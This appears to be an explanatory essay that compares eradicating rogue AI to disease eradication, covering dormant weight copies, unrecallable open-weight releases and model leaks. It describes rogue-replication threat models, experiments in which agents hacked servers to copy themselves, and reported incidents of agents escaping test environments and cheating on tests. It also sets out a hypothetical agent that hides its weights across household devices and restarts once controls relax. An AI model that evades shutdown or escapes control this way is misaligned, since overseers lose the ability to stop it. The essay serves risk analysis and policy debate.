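# Stored Copies and New Model Releases as Obstacles to Eradicating Rogue AI

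## What eradicating a rogue AI would mean

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps running and acting outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. Even if people find and turn off every computer it runs on, its files can remain on a backup disk or a file-sharing network, and someone can load them again years later. AI developers also keep publishing new models that anyone may download, and a new rogue AI could start from any of them. Whether people could ever eradicate rogue AI for good, as they did smallpox, depends on how much these two facts matter in practice and on what counts as eradication.

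### The parts of an AI agent

Most of these systems are agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides such an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness runs a loop in which it turns the model's output into actions, such as a command on a computer, and feeds the results back as the model's next input. The scaffold adds tools, memory and other services. In a wider sense, "scaffolding" means everything around the model that makes it an agent able to act, namely the program, prompts, tools and stored notes.

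The model itself is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to its input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. An adapter, a small add-on file loaded alongside the weights, can change a model's behaviour without replacing them. Two agents may therefore share the same weights and differ only in an adapter or in their notes.

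These files are small enough to fit on a shop-bought disk. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 122 billion weights. The file takes up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight, so a one-terabyte portable drive can hold eight copies.

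Running the model requires two H100s, specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Cloud companies rent out the pair for $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 for a full year. A smaller model from the same family, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single older processor at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. The drive in the drawer costs nothing after its purchase and needs neither electricity nor a network connection.

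A running agent is also easier to notice than a stored file. Air and colleagues list the traces that a self-copying agent leaves: large file transfers, unusual patterns of processor use, new server processes, and network scans. They add that much of this looks like ordinary machine-learning work, so detection is far from assured. A stored file leaves none of these traces. It is a dormant copy, a set of weights that does nothing until a person or a program runs it. Loading and running a dormant copy is a restart.

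Running systems and dormant copies call for different countermeasures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what an AI system at large would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Authorities can attack a running system through these dependencies. A dormant copy has hardly any of them, so a power cut that stops every rogue agent in a country leaves the copies stored on drives there intact.

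### When an AI counts as rogue

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides more important issues. The objection has some force against definitions that rest on motive. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, a 2025 paper that follows the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped human control and also pursues its own goals. Whether a system has its own goals is hard to check and hardly matters for eradication, so loss of control is the better test. An agent that keeps working on a task long after its owner has lost the means to stop it poses the same practical problem as one pursuing its own goals.

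The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes its test environment but stops when an engineer shuts it down would be a worrying incident, but it would not meet that definition, and "eradication" would be too strong a word for the clean-up.

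Eradication is needed when a population of agents keeps itself going. This case is usually called "rogue replication", after the threat model published in November 2024 by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The idea is older than the name. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces it through METR's "autonomous replication and adaptation" and similar schemes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which broadly share three key abilities: acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement. Self-replication has a fairly exact meaning in this literature. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying, without supervision, a complete working replica on other machines, with weights, application code and runtime environment.

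Replication alone does not make a population last. METR, in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, describes rogue replication as the ability to acquire the resources needed to operate independently of humans, maintain those resources, and evade shutdown by humans. An agent with a stolen password might acquire resources briefly. To do all three, it has to pay for or steal computing time month after month while fraud investigators and the police look for it. If it succeeds, the result is the self-sustaining population that Reid and colleagues describe, which outlives its original task on an open internet where no single party has the power to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher sketches a version in which each agent is unsophisticated but the population is still hard to eradicate, because the agents are everywhere, copy themselves and adapt to evade removal.

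It is much less clear how large such a population could grow. Agents need machines with suitable processors, and Air and colleagues note that few servers on the public internet have them. They expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers that are both reachable and open to attack. That limit is loosening, since the smaller Qwen models can already run on the best consumer graphics cards. METR instead stressed reliability. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, which is easier than evading the police. METR therefore judged rogue replication very unlikely within the following six months, a period that ended in spring 2026.

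AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from those thresholds in the 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Air and colleagues, who recount these changes, found that success at their copying task rose steeply over roughly the same period.

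### Five levels of success against a disease

Infectious disease specialists have long debated what it means to be rid of a disease, and their terms are more careful than those used for AI. In March 1997, specialists at the Dahlem Workshop agreed on a ranked list of five outcomes. *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) lists them with an example of each. The right-hand column of the table below applies each outcome to rogue AI.

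| Outcome | What it requires | Example from disease | Counterpart for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts bring cases or harm down to a locally acceptable level, and the efforts continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Rogue agents keep turning up, and operators stop enough of them to keep the damage tolerable |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of the disease in a defined area, and the efforts continue | Neonatal tetanus | Rogue agents may reach a country's networks, but defences keep them from doing harm there |
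| Elimination of infection | No infections in a defined area, and the efforts continue | Measles, polio | No rogue agent runs in the country, and operators watch for new arrivals |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere in the world, permanently, and the efforts can stop | Smallpox | No rogue agent runs anywhere, and nobody needs to go on hunting for them |
| Extinction | The pathogen exists neither in nature nor in any laboratory | None | No copy exists anywhere, in use or in storage |

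Geographic boundaries suit AI less well than disease, because a virus has to travel inside a body or an insect, whereas a set of weights can cross an ocean as quickly as it can be downloaded. For AI, the "defined area" might more sensibly be one cloud company's data centres or one organisation's network than a country.

The distinction between the last two rows, eradication and extinction, matters most here, though specialists have not always drawn it. Dowdle cites an older definition, from T. A. Cockburn, that equates eradication with the extinction of the pathogen. Under that definition, a rogue AI would not be eradicated while even one forgotten backup remained, so nobody could claim success without knowing the contents of every disk on Earth. The Dahlem definition is based on infections instead. Applied to rogue AI, it defines eradication as the permanent worldwide reduction of active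 cases to zero, so that control measures are no longer necessary. An active case is a rogue agent that is running.

Suppose investigators stop every machine running a particular rogue agent, but one investigator keeps a copy of the agent's weights on an unplugged drive in a locked evidence room. As long as the room stays locked, the agent is eradicated in the Dahlem sense, because there are no active cases and no network operator has to do anything about the drive. It is not extinct, because the drive still exists. Dowdle likewise counts smallpox as eradicated although laboratories still hold the virus.

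The lock is strictly speaking a control measure, but the smallpox precedent suggests that guarding a known store in a known place does not count against eradication, because everyone else can stop working on the problem. Eradication is much harder to claim when nobody knows where the copies are. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that, before its defeat, splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news indicates that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, the program sends a prewritten prompt that restarts the agent across those devices, though it runs slowly and with long delays. This hypothetical scenario assumes an agent with considerable skill at breaking into other people's devices. If it did happen, the number of active cases would stay at zero only while the emergency measures lasted. Gruetzemacher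 would call the agent contained but the threat not yet neutralised, which is elimination at best on the Dahlem ladder.

A rogue AI is not extinct as long as a dormant copy of it exists. Whether it counts as eradicated depends on how likely the copy is to be restarted and on who has to keep working to prevent that.

### Old copies and new models

Epidemiologists call a place where a pathogen persists between outbreaks a reservoir. For a rogue AI, the reservoir is the set of dormant copies from which it can return after the active copies have stopped. An agent that returns this way belongs to the same lineage, which consists of the copies and modified versions descended from one original rogue agent.

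It can be hard to decide which stored copies belong to this reservoir. If a rogue agent runs on weights stolen from a company, or on weights that it has altered, its dormant copies are distinct files that investigators could recognise. But an agent that runs on an unmodified open-weight model uses the same file that researchers and hobbyists keep for harmless purposes, and the rest of the agent is a few pages of text and code. Extinction in the literal sense would then require deleting a popular public model from every computer in the world.

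New releases are a separate obstacle. Developers publish new open-weight models about every few months, whereas no one releases new relatives of the smallpox virus at that pace. Each new model can be the basis for a rogue agent unrelated to any earlier one. Reseeding is the arrival of such a model, and re-emergence is the appearance of an unrelated rogue agent. A newer model may also be a better basis for a rogue agent than an older one. In experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never completed the copying task, while its successor of the same size completed it in 13 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse.

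Destroying every stored copy of one rogue AI lineage would not stop next month's model from giving rise to another, and halting all new releases would leave the existing copies intact. An eradication goal should therefore specify whether it covers one lineage or all of them. Dormant copies are the main obstacle to eradicating a single lineage. Eradicating all rogue AI would also cover lineages that do not exist yet, which makes it more like eradicating infectious disease than eradicating smallpox.

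### The evidence up to December 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining population of rogue AI agents, though several of the parts have appeared separately. In experiments published in May 2026, agents broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and installed working copies of open-weight models there, as researchers had instructed. Outside such experiments, Techdirt counted three major incidents by early September in which agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions on other people's systems. The best known was the July attack by some 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where people download models. Techdirt's accounts of the three incidents describe break-ins, false identities and cheating on tests, but not agents that secured computers of their own and stayed there.

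METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct assessment of how near that step might be. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" at the time, meaning sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring, but METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and could redact what they had shared, so the report is better evidence of what the agents can do than of what has happened inside the companies.

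No population of rogue AIs is on record, so nobody has had to eradicate one. The closest experience comes from efforts to get rid of other things that survive in storage, such as viruses in freezers and seeds in the soil.

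## Leaked and open-weight models: how copies spread and why they cannot be recalled

Companies have tried several times to take back model weights that other people had already downloaded. These were ordinary models, and most people who copied them probably wanted a free chatbot or image generator. A rogue agent's weights could spread through the same websites and file-sharing networks.

### The leak of LLaMA in 2023

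On 24 February 2023, Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that applicants had to work for a research institution, a government agency or a non-governmental organisation and accept a non-commercial licence. Meta decided on each application separately. Successful applicants received the weights themselves, so access stayed restricted only as long as all of them kept the files private.

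It held for about a week, until a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the whole package. Torrent users download a file in pieces from one another and pass on the pieces they have. There was therefore no central host that Meta could ask to delete the file, and a torrent keeps working as long as somebody with a full copy stays online. CyberScoop soon found LLaMA in various torrents, and someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

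Meta did not deny that LLaMA had leaked. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended how Meta had released the model. Meta was also asking websites to take LLaMA down. Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, passed on one of these requests and warned users not to upload the weights.

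On 20 March an agent for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice naming one repository, llama-dl, which it said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it (Meta, 2023). Other users had already copied the repository, and the agent wrote that most or all of those copies also infringed. GitHub took the content down only briefly. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the repository's owner filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. A win for Meta would have closed one route to the files, but the torrents and the copies people had already downloaded would have remained.

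LLaMA is still easy to find. In October 2026, more than three and a half years after the leak, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, gave a guest lecture at Harvard. His slides, *Open Language Models* (2026), include a timeline of key open-weight models. The first entry, LLaMA, links to the largest version, which has 65 billion weights, on Hugging Face. An account called "huggyllama", not Meta, uploaded that copy.

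The case does not show what a determined search lasting several years would have achieved. Meta probably lost most of its reason to pursue copies of the old model in July 2023, when it released the next one, Llama 2, with open weights.

### Models that publishers withdrew

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a mandatory test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet.

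At least one business kept a copy as well. OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had put WizardLM 2 on its servers just before Microsoft withdrew it. The company still invited readers to try the model in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft had made this version by training Mixtral 8x22B, a public model from the French company Mistral, a little further. Even if Microsoft had recalled every copy, anyone could still have used Mixtral to build something similar.

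In July 2026 Microsoft published Mage-Flow, an image generator with four billion weights. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) records that it came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files. The model later disappeared from Hugging Face, but a user called M-vdBerg had downloaded it around 30 July and uploaded a copy. M-vdBerg's page for the copy, also titled *Mage-Flow*, describes the files as byte-identical to the download and lists checksums, short codes computed from the files' contents that let other people confirm their copies match. M-vdBerg offers to delete the mirror if a rights holder asks, but the licence does not oblige anyone else with a copy to do the same.

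The largest case is the nearly 35,000 small models that Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted in *Deepfakes on Demand*. These are public variants of image generators that produce pictures of identifiable people, and most were on a site called Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times per variant on average.

In May 2025 Civitai banned AI models of real people under pressure from payment companies and deleted at least 50,000 of them. The site had announced the ban beforehand, which gave users time to organise. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how hundreds of users gathered in a chat channel, shared a program for transferring models in batches, and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. They gave the files dull names such as "Test model" and built a separate website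 where people could look up a deleted model's new address.

About a tenth of the deleted models were back on a single site within months. The rest may be lost, or they may be on other sites and private disks. The journalist who found the 5,000 had help from two researchers at the University of Zurich, who had kept a list of the deleted files' checksums. A hosting site could use such a list to block exact copies. But changing a single number in a file changes its checksum, so the method only stops people who don't try to get around it.

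### How often strong new models appear

Companies now deliberately release models far stronger than the one Meta tried to contain in 2023. Lambert's timeline lists 18 key open-weight models from February 2023 to August 2026, about one every two to three months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* has a broader count of 324 open models by June 2026, 23 of which beat every earlier open model.

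Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. American companies publish them too. Microsoft's *model monday* series introduced open-weight models from Meta, NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection in a single week, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. To stop the supply, governments would have to restrain several companies in two rival countries.

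Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example of how quickly new open-weight models are released. The Beijing company had published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the new model on 23 October as an online service and promised the weights by 4 November. They appeared on Hugging Face that day, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) noted that others could now run the model independently. One reason the second model could follow so soon is that Moonshot built it by giving Kimi K3 much more of the training that follows the initial reading of text.

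Open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by months. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined set of benchmarks to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

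| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

The gap widens every day until a stronger open model arrives. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Raschka adds that the true gap may be larger, because the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

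Other measurements give a longer delay. The research institute Epoch AI found an average delay of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data and inflate the scores.

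For a rogue agent that has to break into servers, a lag of six or seven months is probably a better guide than the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score. That still gives defenders little time, and a model that trails the best can still be dangerous. Epoch's page *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

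### How one release becomes many files

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, more than twenty times as many as the 122-billion-weight Qwen model that Air and colleagues used in their copying experiments. The Chinese journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, puts the file at about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes at four. The smaller version fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, but no single consumer graphics card has nearly enough memory to run it.

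Storing each weight in fewer bits usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, but cheaper to keep and run. Outsiders routinely compress other companies' models this way. A group called QuantTrio published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version of Kimi K3 in which most weights take up only 2.5 bits. If all 2.8 trillion weights did, the file would be 2.8 trillion × 2.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or just under 0.9 terabytes. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the compressed model fits on one such server. A small company could afford one, though most households could not.

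Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems from a year or less before. Anyone who waits a year can therefore run a similarly capable model without a server.

Some copies leave the weights unchanged. *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* records a complete copy of an earlier Kimi model, with its weights in 62 files, under a different account and name. If Moonshot deleted its own page, that copy would remain.

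People also make derivatives by training a public model further. Examples include WizardLM 2 and the 35,000 image-model variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted, which came mainly from the Flux and Stable Diffusion families. A derivative may keep nearly all the original's abilities, but its weights differ, so a search for the original's checksum misses it.

Businesses hold many of the copies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, were open-weight. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models. Every company that runs such a model on its own machines has at least one copy, and its routine backups may contain more.

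Nobody knows how many copies exist. Hugging Face counts downloads for many models, but not for some, such as M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow, and download counts miss torrents and files that people pass on by disk. Even the weights of a closed model exist in many places. Developers spread a model over many processors during training and save numerous intermediate versions, as Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, considers proving that a developer has deleted every copy an unsolved problem.

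### What a developer can hold back

Developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public, but they can choose what to train it on before release. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from two later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of how well the model exploits software flaws, the score fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent after the removal.

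Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor had scored 33 per cent on that test. Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher. The removal reduced this gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. On these figures, the published model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. Hacking probably depends largely on general skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) presents the removal as a response to growing fears of AI-powered attacks.

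Safeguards in an open-weight model stop people who use it as released, but not those willing to retrain it. Anyone who has the weights can continue the training, whether to try to put back what the developer left out or to undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Microsoft did something similar, openly and for a legitimate purpose, when it trained DeepSeek-R1, which blocked or slanted its answers on certain subjects, on about 350,000 examples covering those subjects. According to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*, the new version answered 99.3 per cent of the questions in Microsoft's test of blocked topics and reasoned about as well as before.

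Companies that keep their weights private can watch for misuse, close a customer's account or correct a fault overnight, but they can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. A licence can set terms for using that copy but cannot physically prevent misuse. Lambert describes several licences with special conditions. GLM-5.3's requires a security review from companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, and Google's terms for the early Gemma models give Google the right to restrict their use remotely. Courts have not tested many of these conditions, and Google moved to an ordinary permissive licence for Gemma 4. A licence might make a large firm careful, but it would do little to deter a thief and cannot constrain a rogue agent.

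Moonshot ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for twelve days before it published the weights. During such a period, a company can see how people misuse a model and withhold the weights if necessary, which it can no longer do once they are public.

### The arguments over open release

Among the reasons people favour open release, Lambert mentions scientific progress, users' freedom and the danger of leaving so powerful a technology to a few firms. He also mentions a commercial motive, since investors and large companies gain when the models they depend on become cheap. Researchers can examine the inside of an open model, which they cannot do through a company's online service. Mozilla gives examples of people large firms would be unlikely to serve, such as East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

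Open models also help with defence. A hospital or software maker can use one to look for flaws in its own systems without sending sensitive code to another company. The ability that lets GLM-5.3 attack an unfinished Firefox update could also help Mozilla decide which fixes to ship first. Defenders also lose any hacking skill that Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Many supporters of open-weight models see the permanence of a release as an advantage. If companies could recall any model, they could also cut off everyone using it. In February 2026 Microsoft shut down its online service for the retrained DeepSeek model. Its customers had to find an alternative, but anyone with the weights could keep using the model, and Hugging Face still offered the weights. M-vdBerg's stated reason for restoring Mage-Flow was to keep it available to researchers.

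Opponents of open release worry about releases that turn out to be mistakes. Barnett rates 15 developments by how hard it would be for governments to reverse them, and puts the release of a catastrophically dangerous model among the "almost impossible". Barnett reasons that training one of the best models may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised processors, which governments can find and watch, but running it takes only a few. Once the weights are public, reversing the release would mean monitoring even small groups of processors all over the world. Barnett thinks the authorities would have some chance of stopping the spread if the weights were shared only with a limited group, although they could hardly be sure that nobody had made further copies. LLaMA was first released in this limited way.

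Barnett does not think today's models are catastrophically dangerous and would let people keep running them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about future models and whether anyone would recognise a dangerous one in time. Open models lag closed ones by some months, so closed models show which abilities open models are likely to have next. This early warning helps only if someone tests the closed models for the right abilities and open-weight developers are willing to hold back as a result. Barnett expects no clear signal before the point of no return and would rather act early.

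The objection that release is irreversible is strongest for models more capable than any already available to download. When several models of the same strength are already public, one more adds little to what a rogue agent could run on. In yaroslavvb's count, 23 of 324 releases, or about seven per cent, exceeded what was already public. A policy aimed at these few would leave most open development alone, though it would affect the models that developers are proudest of.

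Neither of the two leading AI powers has chosen such a policy. The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Officials in Beijing could use such licences to delay or refuse a future release, but not to recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people abroad have been downloading since 4 November.

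## Yellow fever and Guinea worm: animal reservoirs and the tests of whether a disease can be eradicated

Eradicating rogue AI may still be possible even if there are copies that nobody can recall. Infectious disease specialists have often had to judge whether a campaign could succeed while the pathogen survived somewhere hard to reach, and they have written down the conditions they look for. The campaign against yellow fever failed because the virus also lives in forest monkeys. Guinea worm also infects dogs, but the campaign against it may still succeed.

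### What makes a disease eradicable

The specialists at the 1997 Dahlem Workshop also agreed on three main signs that eradication is feasible. Dowdle lists them as an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test for infections that could spread further, and a pathogen that needs humans to complete its life cycle. Such a pathogen has no reservoir in other vertebrates and cannot multiply in the environment. Eradication also requires political and financial support.

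The method of stopping transmission has to work everywhere, not only in rich countries. Good sewers and clinics may rid one region of a disease that other regions have no way to stop. Dowdle therefore wants planners to test the whole strategy in a limited area first.

Testing matters most near the end of a campaign, when the work is mainly a search for remaining cases and a single missed case can start a new outbreak. The test must also be simple enough for poorly equipped laboratories to use.

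If a pathogen also lives in animals, it can return after the last human case, so people can never stop control measures. Dowdle allows an exception where people have effective tools against the pathogen in those animals.

An eradication campaign needs support until the disease is gone, because eradication costs more than control in the short run and a war in one country can delay eradication worldwide. A failed campaign also damages the credibility of the health services that ran it.

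The International Task Force for Disease Eradication applied criteria of this kind to more than 80 infectious diseases and in 1993 judged six of them eradicable, including Guinea worm. Its checklist also covered how long a disease can relapse, which matters for anything that can lie dormant. Dowdle warns that research can change such verdicts by removing an obstacle, but with Guinea worm it revealed a new one.

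### Yellow fever in the forest

In 1900 a US Army commission in Cuba under Walter Reed confirmed that the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* carries yellow fever from person to person. The mosquito lives around houses and breeds in water jars, tanks and gutters. The following year William Gorgas, the army's chief sanitary officer in Havana, sent inspectors from house to house to empty, cover or oil standing water. Yellow fever disappeared from the city within months.

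In the 1910s the Rockefeller Foundation set out to eradicate yellow fever. Survivors of the disease are immune for life, so an outbreak in a small town soon runs out of people to infect. The planners reasoned that the virus could last only in a few large cities, where births and immigration kept supplying people without immunity. They expected that if they cleared the mosquitoes from those cities, the disease would die out everywhere else.

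The theory seemed to hold until 1928, when yellow fever broke out in Rio de Janeiro after about twenty years without it. In 1932 Fred Soper, who directed the foundation's work in Brazil, and his colleagues studied an outbreak in a rural valley in the state of Espírito Santo and found no *Aedes aegypti* there. Further research showed that the virus also circulates among forest monkeys, carried by mosquitoes that breed in tree holes. People catch it while felling trees or doing other forest work. If they then travel to a town, *Aedes aegypti* can spread it from them to others.

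Nobody could clear the mosquitoes from the Amazon or immunise its monkeys, so the foundation gave up trying to eradicate the virus. Health authorities relied instead on a vaccine developed in the 1930s and a long campaign to remove *Aedes aegypti* from the Americas. The campaign freed many countries of the mosquito, but the mosquito later returned. Yellow fever still occurs in Africa and South America. A single dose of the vaccine usually protects a person for life, but vaccinating people does not remove the virus from monkeys.

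### Guinea worm in dogs

There is no vaccine or drug for Guinea worm, but its life cycle is easy to interrupt. Tiny water fleas in ponds eat the worm's larvae, and people swallow the fleas when they drink the water. Ten to fourteen months later, a worm about three feet long comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg or foot. Many sufferers cool the blister in a pond, where the worm releases thousands of new larvae.

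The Carter Center, a charity founded by Jimmy and Rosalynn Carter, has led the campaign against Guinea worm since 1986. About 3.5 million people in 21 countries then caught the disease each year, according to its *10 Guinea Worm Cases Reported Last Year, Lowest on Record* (2026). Volunteers taught villagers to filter their water through cloth and kept patients out of ponds, and health workers treated the water with Abate, a chemical that kills the water fleas that carry the worm. By 2010 cases had fallen by 99.9 per cent.

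The World Health Organization's *Summary of the Fortieth Meeting of the International Task Force* (2026) explains that after this success, there seemed to be little need for research into the parasite's biology. Scientists had seen infected animals before, but had assumed that they were misdiagnosed, that they could not pass the worm on, or that they were too few to sustain it. The programme then found infected dogs in Chad in 2012 and infected baboons in Ethiopia in 2013. Geneticists later showed that people and animals carry worms from the same populations, and found parent and offspring worms in different kinds of host. Stopping transmission between people would therefore not be enough to eradicate the disease.

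The programme now asks people to tie up their dogs and bury fish guts, since dogs probably catch the worm by eating raw fish as well as by drinking. It also pays cash rewards for reports of infected animals. In 2025 Chad's programme had dogs and cats tied up in 777 high-risk villages and treated the water in 638 with Abate. The country's animal infections fell from 281 to 146 in a year, and the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026) reports a 92 per cent fall in dog infections since 2020.

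The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026) gives the worldwide counts for 2025.

| Country | Human cases, 2025 | Infected animals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 445 |
| Chad | 4 | 146 |
| Angola | 0 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 17 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 5 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 684 |

Dogs made up 622 of the 684 animals. Human cases fell from 15 in 2024 to a record low, but the number of infected animals rose slightly from 664. It had been 854 in 2023, according to *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. WHO certified Cameroon free of the worm in 2007, but the worm returned from Chad in 2019, and WHO declared it endemic in Cameroon again in April 2026.

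The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) records one human case in the first four months of 2026, a 29-year-old Ethiopian who had drunk unfiltered water from forest ponds that baboons also used. In November 2024, around the time he probably caught the worm, a baboon with five emerging worms was found about 24 kilometres from his village. Nobody has shown that the two infections were connected. Cameroon found 88 infected animals between January and April, down from 250 in the same months of 2025. In the Chadian province of Moyen-Chari, the number of infected animals fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025, but Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported 32 by late November.

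All these figures leave out infections that nobody noticed. No molecular test can yet detect the worm before it emerges. In 2025, researchers tested the blood of 800 dogs in Chad for antibodies. Some apparently healthy dogs from affected areas tested positive, while none from an unaffected district did. Related parasites may explain some of the positives, but genetic evidence also suggests that infections were missed in every affected country.

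Forecasts for ridding Chad of Guinea worm differ widely. In one model, Chad could eliminate the worm with existing tools, but perhaps not until about 2050. In another, infections in Chad's dogs end before 2030 if enough owners tie up their dogs and Abate works well enough. WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) says the goal "still feels some distance away".

Guinea worm is still more likely to be eradicated than yellow fever because most of the infected animals live in villages and have owners. Baboons and other wild animals are harder to reach. No one knows whether small wild carnivores could sustain the worm on their own.

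### The criteria applied to rogue AI

For rogue AI, an infection corresponds to a machine running a rogue agent. Stored weights and public model libraries may correspond to the infected dogs and monkeys. No population of rogue agents exists to test the comparison, so it is based on how the software works.

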